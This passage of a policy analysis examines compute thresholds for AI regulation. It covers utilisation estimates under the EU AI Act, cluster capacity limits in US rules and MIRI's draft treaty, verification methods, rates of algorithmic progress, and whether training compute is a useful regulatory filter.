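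A developer that buys private synthetic data from another company's closed model can't calculate the compute used from token counts, because it doesn't know how many parameters the model uses. It also can't measure the compute directly, because it has no access to the chips. The Commission's rules still count that compute, so the developer has to guess the amount.

### How to improve the estimates

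The simplest improvement would be for the Commission to define U as MFU. The definition should specify that the numerator includes only operations that count under the Act, that the peak is for the same number format as H, and that the average covers every hour included in L. This would rule out using a monitor reading for U, whether by mistake or on purpose.

Developers should also report both estimates, as Erben and colleagues recommend. At present they send the Commission one number with two significant figures and a description of how they got it. Erben and colleagues would use the geometric mean of the two estimates to decide whether a model exceeds the threshold. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, each is within about 18% of that mean. (In their annex they write "harmonic mean" instead, but for a factor of 1.4 the two means differ by less than 2%.) It would be reasonable to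 question a gap of more than a factor of two, which is about one standard deviation above the average gap in their sample.

U should come with a counter reading so that the second estimate is a real check. I think this matters more than the choice of average. NVIDIA found its miscounted jobs only by comparing two measurements that could disagree. A regulator that received two versions of the same calculation would have missed them.

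The main drawback of reporting both is that developers would have to disclose confidential information. The architecture-based method requires the number of active parameters and the amount of training data, which many developers keep secret. The number of chips and hours is less sensitive. The Commission must legally protect trade secrets, and it already advises developers who contest their classification to submit details of this kind.

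Both estimates depend on good records, which are best kept for each job. Records for each chip would be unwieldy, since a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, according to Erben and colleagues. An average for the whole cluster would mix training with other work. A record for each job would list its chips and hours, its counter reading, the tokens it processed, and the model it was for.

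Much of this information already exists. Scheduling software makes compute harder to attribute, but it also has to record which job holds which chips, and that log is what attribution needs. Pedersen and colleagues show that counter readings can be added for every job without changing the training code. One NVIDIA lab already displays them to its researchers, and another group uses them to monitor runs on thousands of GPUs. The readings need to be taken at least every 30 seconds because the chip averages tensor-core activity over at most that long.

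Developers would still decide which jobs were failed experiments and which contributed to the model, and a log can't show whether they labelled a job honestly. Erben and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and looking more closely at models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. For developers that rent their chips, the EU could check the number of chips and hours against the cloud company's records, though it may need new legal powers to obtain them.

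## Limits that count installed hardware

A regulator can enforce a capacity limit by counting chips, without those job records. The limit is based on how many operations per second a cluster's chips could perform at peak, whatever the owner does with them. Better software raises the share of that peak the chips deliver but doesn't change the peak itself, so the owner of a cluster just under the limit can double its output without breaking the rule.

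### Rules and proposals

The White House set one such threshold in an October 2023 executive order on AI. Companies had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that was housed in a single data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the U.S. Code.

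Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers and about 51,000 with 8-bit numbers. The order didn't specify a format. The format would determine whether a site like Huawei's in Horinger reaches the threshold, since its 81,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 1.6×10^20 operations per second with 8-bit numbers and about half that with 16-bit ones.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a detailed version of the rule (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal dropped the condition that the machines share a data centre and raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. Owners would have had to file quarterly reports, ignore the doubled peak speed that chipmakers quote for matrices with many zeros, and count a multiplication plus an addition as two operations. The proposal did not specify a number format. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded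 its thresholds for models and clusters. The order behind the proposal was revoked four months later.

Proposals for international agreements would go further and ban large clusters or put them under supervision. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the limits in two of them. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for clusters above 10^17 FLOP/s and ban those above 10^19. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, sets both limits ten times higher.

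*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes the lowest limit. It would require clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in declared facilities under international monitoring. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps that number.

| Rule | Limit | Size in H100s (16-bit) | Consequence | Status |
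|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 | reporting | revoked January 2025 |
| BIS proposal, 2024 | 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 | quarterly reporting | proposed under the revoked order |
| BIS remote-access rule, 2026 | 12 million TPP | 760 | export licence | in force since November 2026 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP/s | 100 and 10,000 | licence, then ban | proposal |
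| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP/s | 1,000 and 101,000 | licence, then ban | proposal |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | monitored facility | proposal |

The BIS remote-access rule is an export control, but it works like a capacity limit because it adds up the peak performance that a data centre provides to Chinese companies.

### How software shortens the time to a large model

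The international proposals pair a capacity limit with a limit on total training compute. MIRI's drafters explain that limiting the speed of unmonitored hardware would make an illegally large training run infeasibly slow. The time such a run needs is:

time to reach a training total = total ÷ (peak capacity × utilisation)

Utilisation here is the share of the cluster's peak FLOP/s that goes into the run, which equals the allocation rate times model FLOP utilisation (MFU). A cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s would need 11.6 days to perform 10^26 FLOP at full utilisation, 29 days at 40% and 58 days at 20%.

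| Capacity limit | Training total | At 100% | At 40% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP/s (2023 order) | 10^26 FLOP | 11.6 days | 29 days | 58 days |
| 10^20 FLOP/s (*Keep the Future Human*) | 10^27 FLOP | 116 days | 289 days | 1.6 years |
| 10^19 FLOP/s (*A Narrow Path*) | 10^27 FLOP | 3.2 years | 7.9 years | 15.8 years |
| 16 H100s, 8-bit (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 1.0 years | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |

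A developer that raises its utilisation from 20% to 50% cuts each of these times by 60%, so the 58 days in the first row become 23. Most of that gain has to come from training software. Scheduling and pooling matter more for the other work a capped cluster does, such as inference. *Keep the Future Human* proposes limits on inference as well as training, and a company that ran its rarely used models on shared hardware could serve more customers under the same cap.

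*Article V*, from If Anyone Builds It, is an earlier version of MIRI's draft and accompanies a book by two of the institute's leaders. Its notes give the calculation behind the 16-chip limit. The calculation assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which the notes describe as "realistic but optimistic". Sixteen H100s would then take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the prohibited total of 10^24.

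Since 50% is already the top of NVIDIA's healthy range, software can't shorten those two years by much. At the 80% of peak that an H100 reaches in pure matrix multiplication, the run would still take 15 months. If the drafters had assumed 20%, they would have expected the run to take five years, and better software could have cut that to 15 months.

Developers can also get more operations out of the same hardware by changing number formats. MIRI defines an H100-equivalent by TPP, which stays the same when a switch to 8-bit numbers doubles a chip's speed. The draft treaty counts each 8-bit operation in full towards the training total. The calculation in *Article V* allows for this, but a limit based on 16-bit peak performance would be off by a factor of two for any developer that can train with 8-bit numbers.

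### What utilisation to assume

A regulator can avoid erosion by assuming from the start that chips will run at full speed. Suppose it wants no unlicensed cluster to be able to perform 10^26 FLOP in less than 60 days. The table shows the limit it would set under four assumptions about utilisation, and how long a cluster at that limit would really take to perform 10^26 FLOP.

| Assumed utilisation | Limit | H100s allowed | Actual time at 20% | Actual time at 50% |
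|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9×10^19 FLOP/s | 19,500 | 300 days | 120 days |
| 80% | 2.4×10^19 FLOP/s | 24,400 | 240 days | 96 days |
| 50% | 3.9×10^19 FLOP/s | 39,000 | 150 days | 60 days |
| 20% | 9.6×10^19 FLOP/s | 97,500 | 60 days | 24 days |

No scheduler or compiler can get around the limit in the first row, but it restricts owners whose chips run at 20% to a fifth of the hardware they would need for a 60-day run. The 80% row is nearly as safe, at least for H100s, and allows a quarter more chips. The 80% figure would need checking for every new chip, since a similar test of the GB200 reached only 55%.

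The limit in the last row matches today's typical clusters, but it fails as soon as a developer improves its software. At 50% utilisation the run takes 24 days instead of 60, and the regulator would have to cut the limit from 97,500 chips to 39,000 to bring it back to 60. An owner who had legally bought 90,000 chips would then have to dismantle more than half of them or apply for a licence.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the technical body could immediately tighten the limit on cluster size if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it, and the council's first members, the United States and China, would each have a veto. *Article V* mentions 8 H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit. With that limit, reaching 10^24 FLOP would again take two years if utilisation doubled from 50% to 100%.

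The burden of a strict assumption depends on what happens to owners above the limit. Under a reporting rule, they only fill in forms. BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would take the companies it covered a combined 5,000 hours a year, so even a limit five times lower would probably have been manageable. Under a ban, the same assumption could stop an owner from building a cluster that would never have been used to train a frontier model. MIRI's draft falls in between, because Article V would let owners keep using their chips remotely after moving them to a monitored facility.

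A regulator could also try to measure the performance each cluster can deliver in practice. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, acknowledge that memory speed and the links between chips often keep a cluster well below its theoretical speed. They would use those figures for secondary checks, because they consider them too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger. A limit on delivered performance would also give owners a reason to keep their software inefficient or make it appear so.

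### What counts as one cluster

Raising a cluster's utilisation from 20% can increase its output at most fivefold, but linking clusters has no such ceiling. By the calculation in *Article V*, nine clusters of 16 H100s would together reach 10^24 FLOP in 81 days if they could train one model without losing efficiency. *Article V* gives the mid-2025 price of 16 H100s as $500,000, so the nine clusters would cost about $4.5 million. The definition of a cluster can therefore matter more than the assumed utilisation.

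Suppose a company has two data centres, each with a peak of 6×10^19 FLOP/s, connected by a 200-gigabit-per-second link. Its scheduler presents all the chips to users as one pool.

| Definition | Test | Result for the two sites |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | one data centre, and a network above 100 Gbit/s | two clusters, neither above 10^20 |
| BIS proposal, 2024 | a network above 300 Gbit/s, in any location | two clusters (one if the link were 400 Gbit/s) |
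| MIRI's draft treaty | same place, or links above 25 Gbit/s in total, or networked to work together | one cluster |

Location is the easiest of these tests to check, since an inspector can walk through a building. It is also the easiest to get around, because a company can build two halls some distance apart. A location test can also group hardware from unrelated companies. Under MIRI's draft, three servers with eight H100s each form a covered cluster if they are in the same building. Companies that rent space in the same hall could therefore exceed the limit together, unless the treaty also required the chips to have a common owner.

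Network speed more closely tracks what the chips can do together. The American texts don't specify whether parallel links count separately, which might let an owner stay under the threshold by replacing one fast cable with several slower ones. MIRI's draft adds up the speeds of parallel links and sets its threshold at 25 gigabits per second because home internet connections are slower than that.

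Even 25 gigabits per second may be enough for some kinds of training. At that speed, sending a full set of adjustments for a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 3.2 terabytes, would take about 17 minutes. That is too slow to do after every batch, since each batch takes only about 22 seconds in a 90-day run. If the sites combined their work once every 500 batches, the exchanges would add only about 9% to the training time, though the model might not learn as well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have already pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

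MIRI's drafters responded to this risk by adding a memory limit. *Article II* in *If Anyone Builds It* counted only computing speed, but the later draft also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In the simplest kind of distributed training, each site holds its own copy of the model, and a copy of V4-Pro wouldn't fit within that limit. Barnett also discusses a memory limit, a lower limit on cluster size, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he expects that competent adversaries might evade the traffic checks.

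The remaining test is common control, meaning whether one owner or scheduler can assign the chips to the same work. Only this test deals directly with pooling software. MIRI's phrase "networked to perform workloads together" comes close to it, so an owner could cross the treaty's limit just by installing pooling software. The same could happen under BIS's 2026 export rule.

A common-control rule also covers clusters that can't do what the rule is meant to prevent. Alibaba's 30,000 serving chips would have a combined peak of about 4.4×10^18 FLOP/s if they were all H20s, and 3×10^19 if they were all H800s. The second figure is three times the ban threshold in *A Narrow Path*, yet many serving chips are too scattered for a large pretraining run. A workable compromise would be to require reporting based on common control and ban only chips that also share a fast network. That would leave a gap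 for distributed training, which a regulator could narrow by lowering the network speed cutoff as the methods improve.

### Checking the count

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on how states could check one another's claims, includes the size and speed of computing resources among the things to verify. Size is easier to verify than speed, and an inspector who counts 10,000 H100s knows the most computation they can perform, whatever software they run.

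*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. The table shows the ones most directly relevant to a capacity limit.

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | number and type of chips in a building | usable now | labour-intensive, and not continuous |
| Cloud billing records | chips and chip-hours rented | usable now | miss privately owned clusters |
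| Chip registry | who holds each chip | near-term | says little about chips sold earlier |
| Location checks | roughly where a chip is | near-term | owners might fake signals |
| On-chip metering | operations performed | needs research | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread |

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the reply time puts an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. The paper cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. H100s already contain secure hardware that could answer the challenges.

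A limit based on delivered compute would depend on the method in the last row. NVIDIA built the existing utilisation counters for debugging, so they are open to tampering. A limit based on peak performance needs only the first four methods, which is a practical reason to set it at 80% or 100% utilisation and leave software out of the calculation.

These methods work only on chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. According to the paper, investigators could probably trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

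Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A classifier that the paper cites found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, the power that about 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. An owner actively hiding a cluster might conceal 10,000 chips or more.

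Tightening a limit to keep up with software therefore makes it harder to enforce. The ban in *A Narrow Path* applies at 10^19 FLOP/s, which is about the smallest cluster that satellites can detect. If a regulator divided that limit by five to offset a rise in utilisation from 20% to 100%, it would have to find clusters as small as 2,000 chips. The number of candidate sites also grows as the size threshold falls. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres are above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts.

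Satellites can't help find clusters as small as MIRI's limit of 16 chips, and *Article V* relies mostly on domestic authorities with the power to demand reports, search sales records and interview technicians. It also suggests a staged alternative, in which clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents would be declared in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30 days. But this would give owners of smaller clusters time to hide them.

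Checking whether software has joined several sites into one cluster is harder than counting chips, because an owner can switch the software off before an inspection. Inspectors could look at the cables between sites and at the scheduler's list of machines, which has to include every chip the scheduler can assign.

Chipmakers could also build a cluster's boundary into the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal to limit communication between chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second unless the chips belong to a pre-approved group. The paper calls the idea speculative because no such chips exist and the limit would be less effective if training methods that need little communication spread.

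## Whether thresholds should be revised as software improves

Scheduling, pooling and higher MFU let a developer get more operations from the same chips. They don't change how many operations a model takes to train, so they are no reason to move a threshold that counts those operations. Better algorithms, better training data and longer reasoning at run time give a developer more capability from the same training operations. They may be a reason to move the threshold, because they let a developer build a stronger model without crossing it.

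### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute it takes each year to reach a given capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates an influential 2024 estimate that the compute required falls by a factor of 2.83 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, also from a 2024 study. More recent estimates are mostly higher.

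Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. They then related each model's capability to its training compute:

C = k · log F + b

In the equation C = k log F + b, C is capability and F is training compute in FLOP. The slope k is the rate at which capability rises with log F when the algorithms and data stay the same, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The team estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C constant, log F must fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168 = 1.77 each year, so the required compute falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6.

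The answer depends heavily on k. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a factor of 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50.

In February 2026 Anson Ho, the paper's first author, gave a best guess of 10× a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its higher figure by tracking the least compute any model has needed to match a capability level that other models had already reached. Ho warns that such trend lines are often based on a handful of models.

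These rates may also overstate how quickly a model below a threshold can improve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that much of the measured progress comes from a few innovations that help more at larger scales. In its experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. A developer that stays below a fixed threshold would miss some of these larger gains. The evidence is thin, though, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates to 10^23.

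### How the utilisation gain compares

Training runs are growing at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, 50 times the EU threshold.

The table shows how long each trend takes to match a one-time utilisation gain of 1.2 to 2.5 times.

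| Trend | Factor per year | Time to match 1.2× | Time to match 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, 2024 estimate | 2.83 | 2 months | 11 months |
| Algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues | 6 | 5 weeks | 6 months |
| Algorithmic progress, Ho's best guess | 10 | 4 weeks | 5 months |
| Algorithmic progress, MIRI | 60 | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| Growth in frontier training compute | 5 | 6 weeks | 7 months |

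Even the largest plausible utilisation gain is therefore worth less than a year of either trend.

Higher utilisation could matter more if developers can no longer lengthen their training runs. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times as long each year, and estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, runs will reach that limit around 2027. A developer at the limit needs more chips or higher utilisation to perform more operations. A 2.5-fold utilisation gain would increase compute as much as almost three years of growth in run length at the recent rate.

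Better utilisation can also speed up algorithmic progress, because researchers can use the freed chips for experiments. Parrack estimates that doubling delivered compute makes research about 40% faster. If algorithmic progress sped up by the same proportion, a rate of 6x a year would rise to about 12x. The 17% gain from pooling would raise it only to about 7x. Both results are probably too high for a single developer, because it takes many of its improvements from other companies' published work.

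### Raise the number or lower it

Algorithmic progress and compute growth call for opposite changes to a compute threshold. A regulator that wants to cover every model above a fixed level of capability has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, while one that wants to cover only the most advanced models has to raise it as training runs grow.

| Purpose | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
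| Keep pace with frontier runs (5 times a year) | 5×10^25 | 2.5×10^26 |
| Same capability, algorithms improve 2.83 times a year | 3.5×10^24 | 1.2×10^24 |
| Same capability, algorithms improve 6 times a year | 1.7×10^24 | 2.8×10^23 |
| Same capability, algorithms improve 10 times a year | 10^24 | 10^23 |

At a factor of 6 a year, the two purposes lead to thresholds about 900 times apart after two years. The lower one is close to the 10^23 FLOP above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose.

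The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which supports a threshold that keeps pace with the frontier. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would lower it only as a last resort, because this would also cover many older models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also describes the 10^26 threshold as one that should rise over time so that it affects only a few systems.

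One premise behind this advice now looks weaker. Erben and colleagues wrote that training compute was growing faster than algorithms were improving, but the newer central estimates of algorithmic progress are at least as high as the growth in compute. Raising the threshold still works if the most capable models are also the ones that took the most compute to train, which is usually but not always true. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model.

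Barnett needs the threshold to fall, because his goal is to let governments prevent dangerous models from being trained at all. He cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. MIRI's draft treaty prohibits training at 10^24 FLOP and starts monitoring at 10^22. At a factor of 6 a year, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in about two and a half years. Barnett would therefore also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general. If progress continued until one consumer GPU could train a dangerous model, he thinks compute-based governance would probably be infeasible.

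### Leave it, adjust it or review it

Leaving the threshold unchanged keeps the rules predictable. Developers plan runs that last two to six months, and a change partway through could impose duties they hadn't prepared for. But under a fixed threshold, the list of covered models keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts more than 30 models trained at the scale of GPT-4, the first model above 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues forecast the total for dates up to August 2026, and their intervals ran from 25 to 2,007 models. An authority that has to assess hundreds of models can't examine each one closely.

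Lowering the threshold by a utilisation factor would make this worse. Dividing 10^25 by 2.5 gives 4×10^24, which would cover DeepSeek's V4-Pro on pretraining compute alone, even though a change in utilisation does not make the model more capable. A utilisation correction makes sense for a capacity limit, unless the regulator already assumed full utilisation.

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The full text, which the consultancy DATUREX (2024) reproduces, gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of relevant developments. More efficient hardware makes larger training runs affordable, which is a reason to raise a threshold that tracks the frontier. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower a threshold that tracks a fixed capability.

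The Commission has been slow to use this power. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

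California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The legislature would have to make any change.

Erben and colleagues suggest a review every six months. Training compute roughly doubles in that time, so the regulator would have to set each threshold with the next six months in mind. They also consider an automatic rule that keeps the threshold at one tenth of the largest known run, which would be 5×10^25 with Grok 4 as the reference. This rule needs no negotiation, but a leading developer could influence everyone's threshold by choosing what to disclose about its own runs. They lean towards a permanent expert body that can act between reviews, which would adapt faster but give developers less certainty.

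### Whether compute is a good filter

All of these options assume that training compute is worth measuring. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use it as a first filter, because it rises with capability and developers can estimate it before training. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, add that outsiders can check hardware use without seeing a model's secrets. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny, such as reporting and evaluations.

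Sara Hooker made the opposing case in a 2024 paper for the AI company Cohere. She pointed out that no model then in use met the US criterion of 10^26 FLOP, so the rule rested on a belief about future models rather than evidence of harm from existing ones. Grok 4 has since passed that level, but Hooker's broader objection has held up better. As Ansari summarises it, the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and depends on how people use a model after training.

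The best evidence for Hooker's view comes from reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably based on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. The additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, although o1-high also spends longer on each answer. A developer whose model used 5×10^24 FLOP could add 10% more training compute and still be far below the EU threshold.

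Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, has a similar effect. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. For the same reason, Epoch AI and its coauthors doubt that updating the threshold is enough. Regular updates would work if only pretraining algorithms were improving, but developers are also changing which kinds of training they use, and researchers don't know how much capability each kind adds per operation.

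Defenders of the thresholds reply that a filter only has to find the models worth examining. Epoch AI and its coauthors accept this and expect frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the models that use the most compute. Erben and colleagues point out that developers have tended to reinvest efficiency gains in larger models. Reasoning training may also become easier to see in compute counts. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the compute used for it was growing tenfold every three to five months, a pace that can't last but could make it a large part of the total.

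*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report commissioned by the state's governor, advises regulators not to rely on training compute alone. It suggests that training compute, if used at all, may work best as a first screen that takes little effort to apply. Its objections include that thresholds need frequent updates and that training compute doesn't measure how many people use a model.

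The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often the threshold misses a dangerous model. If it covers a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork, but if it misses a dangerous one, nobody may test that model. A higher threshold covers fewer harmless models and misses more dangerous ones, so raising it is safer in the EU, where the Commission can designate models below the threshold, than under a rule without that power.

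### Triggers beyond the training run

A trigger based on a developer's total compute would cover experiments and other work that the training count leaves out. If final runs take about a tenth of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, a developer whose final run uses 10^26 FLOP would use around 10^27 in total. Counting all compute would also avoid arguments about which experiments contributed to which model. Epoch AI and its coauthors suggest regulating organisations partly for this reason.

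Better utilisation would erode a limit on spending, just as it could have eroded the cost test in New York's original bill, but it would not erode a limit on total FLOP. Bommasani and colleagues also warn against general measures of company size, such as headcount, which could miss a small but influential developer like DeepSeek and include large companies that are only trying out AI. A measure limited to AI research compute would avoid most of these problems.

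Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than compute does. Bommasani and colleagues compare triggers by when a developer can know the result, how easily anyone can measure it and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on the first point because a developer can estimate it before training. Test results arrive only after the model exists, too late to require precautions during training, and they depend on the tools and computing time the tester gives the model. The two methods work better together, with regulators using compute to choose which models to test and the results to decide which duties follow. Regulators could also test some models below the threshold, which a compute filter would miss.

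Reporting inference compute would address capability that developers add after training, which training thresholds don't cover. Ansari gives a hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in one design but only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. This hundredfold gap is far larger than any utilisation gain.

Such a report should count operations or tokens, not chips. When Alibaba pooled 47 of its models, it needed 82% fewer chips to handle the same requests, so a chip count would have wrongly shown an 82% fall in inference. Spending is also a poor measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because of better hardware and competition. A count of operations doesn't depend on chips or prices, and a developer can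 work it out from its token records.

Totals for each model would also raise fewer privacy problems than monitoring individual requests, and Ansari considers privacy a serious obstacle to such monitoring. But the totals wouldn't show whether a developer spent the operations on millions of short answers or on a few very long attempts at a dangerous task. They would also miss people who run openly available models on their own hardware. Barnett notes that if dangerous uses need a lot of inference, they may be possible only on large clusters that a strict regime would already monitor.
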